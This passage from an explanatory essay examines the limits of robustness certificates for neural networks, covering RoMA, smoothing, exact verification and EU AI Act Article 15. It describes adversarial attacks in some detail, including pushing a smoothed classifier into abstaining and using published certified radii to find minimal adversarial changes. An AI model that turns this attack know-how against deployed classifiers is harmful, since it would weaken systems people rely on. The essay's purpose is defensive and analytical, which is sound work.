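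A more basic limitation is that RoMA treats failures as random accidents and doesn't account for attacks. For the earlier linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, RoMA's normality assumption would hold and its tiny failure rate would be correct, but an attacker could still alter the prediction with a small change to the input. A RoMA certificate may therefore help meet Article 15's requirement on errors and faults, but it can't show that a system resists adversarial examples.

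The first stage of the proposal doesn't depend on RoMA. A regulator could publish a perturbation set and an acceptable failure rate, then accept any sound method of showing that a network meets them, including a proof.

### Why a certified model may still be insecure

Smoothing and deterministic verification cover attacks within the ball, but Cullen and colleagues argue that even these certificates are far from ready to secure widely used AI systems. They identify three problems: a certificate does not show whether an input is clean or attacked, practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and users may expect too much from a "guarantee".

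The first problem is that certified radii are unreliable for screening incoming data. In the small network, a clean input at (1, 0) has a radius of 0.25, while an input that an attacker has moved from (0, 0) to (2, 0) has a radius of 0.75. A filter that rejects every input with a radius below 0.5 would reject the clean input and accept the attack.

The problem is worse for inputs far from the training data, where the radius can be larger. At (−100, 0), the small network's margin is still 2.5, and its true radius is 51.25, which is 41 times the radius at the centre. A network can also assign a class to a picture of random static with a large certified radius, because the calculation does not test whether the picture shows any of the classes.

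For inputs from the data distribution, certified radii are often small compared with the changes an attacker can make. Someone who controls a digital image can change its pixels by more than 8/255, and someone who uses a sticker doesn't have to stay within the certified norm ball. An attacker can also try to make a smoothed classifier abstain. If a delivery robot stops whenever its classifier abstains, a small change to the input may be enough to stop it without causing a wrong prediction.

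Publishing certificates may even help attackers. At (−2, 0), the small network's margin is flat, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow. But an exact verifier gives radii of 2.5 at (−2.5, 0), 2.25 at (−2, 0) and 2.0 at (−1.5, 0). Because the radii shrink to the right, an attacker who sees them learns which way to move, and also the smallest step that could succeed. Several of the same researchers tested this idea in *Et Tu Certifications* (2024). Their certificate-based attack found the smallest adversarial change 74 per cent more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10 per cent.

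### What defenders can answer

Distinguishing clean from attacked inputs is a problem mainly when a system computes certificates during use, without knowing the right answers. Part 2 of the ISO standard avoids this problem because a stability criterion relies on prior information about the expected output. A developer who certifies labelled test images knows which predictions are correct. The range properties for aircraft parts even specify the correct output for a whole region. However, certificates computed before deployment don't cover the particular input that arrives later.

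The objection to norm balls applies to only one choice of perturbation set, and researchers have certified others, including sticker-sized patches and the shears produced by an image generator. However, someone must still describe each kind of attack in advance. Rando and colleagues seem right that robustness in a small ball is necessary but not sufficient. A network that fails under invisible changes is unlikely to withstand an attacker who can make visible ones.

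Published radii do leak information, but this doesn't make any certificate false. The leak speeds up the attack only outside the certified ball, and a provider can keep the radii private. Defences that relied on attackers not finding a weakness have a much worse record than certificates.

Ladner and colleagues call formal guarantees essential for certification and reliability in safety-critical uses such as robotics and autonomous systems. This is compatible with the security critique, because guarantees can be essential without being sufficient. Their claim also concerns accidents as much as attacks. A proof that a controller never gives a dangerous command within its operating range is valuable even if nobody is attacking it.

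The strongest remaining objection is that the word "certified" can mislead buyers. An adversarial example is only one of the attacks that Article 15 mentions, and a robustness certificate gives no protection against poisoned training data or stolen information. Even for adversarial examples, buyers may not realize how few inputs have a guarantee. For Kaulen's CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, almost two thirds of the test images are misclassified or uncertified.
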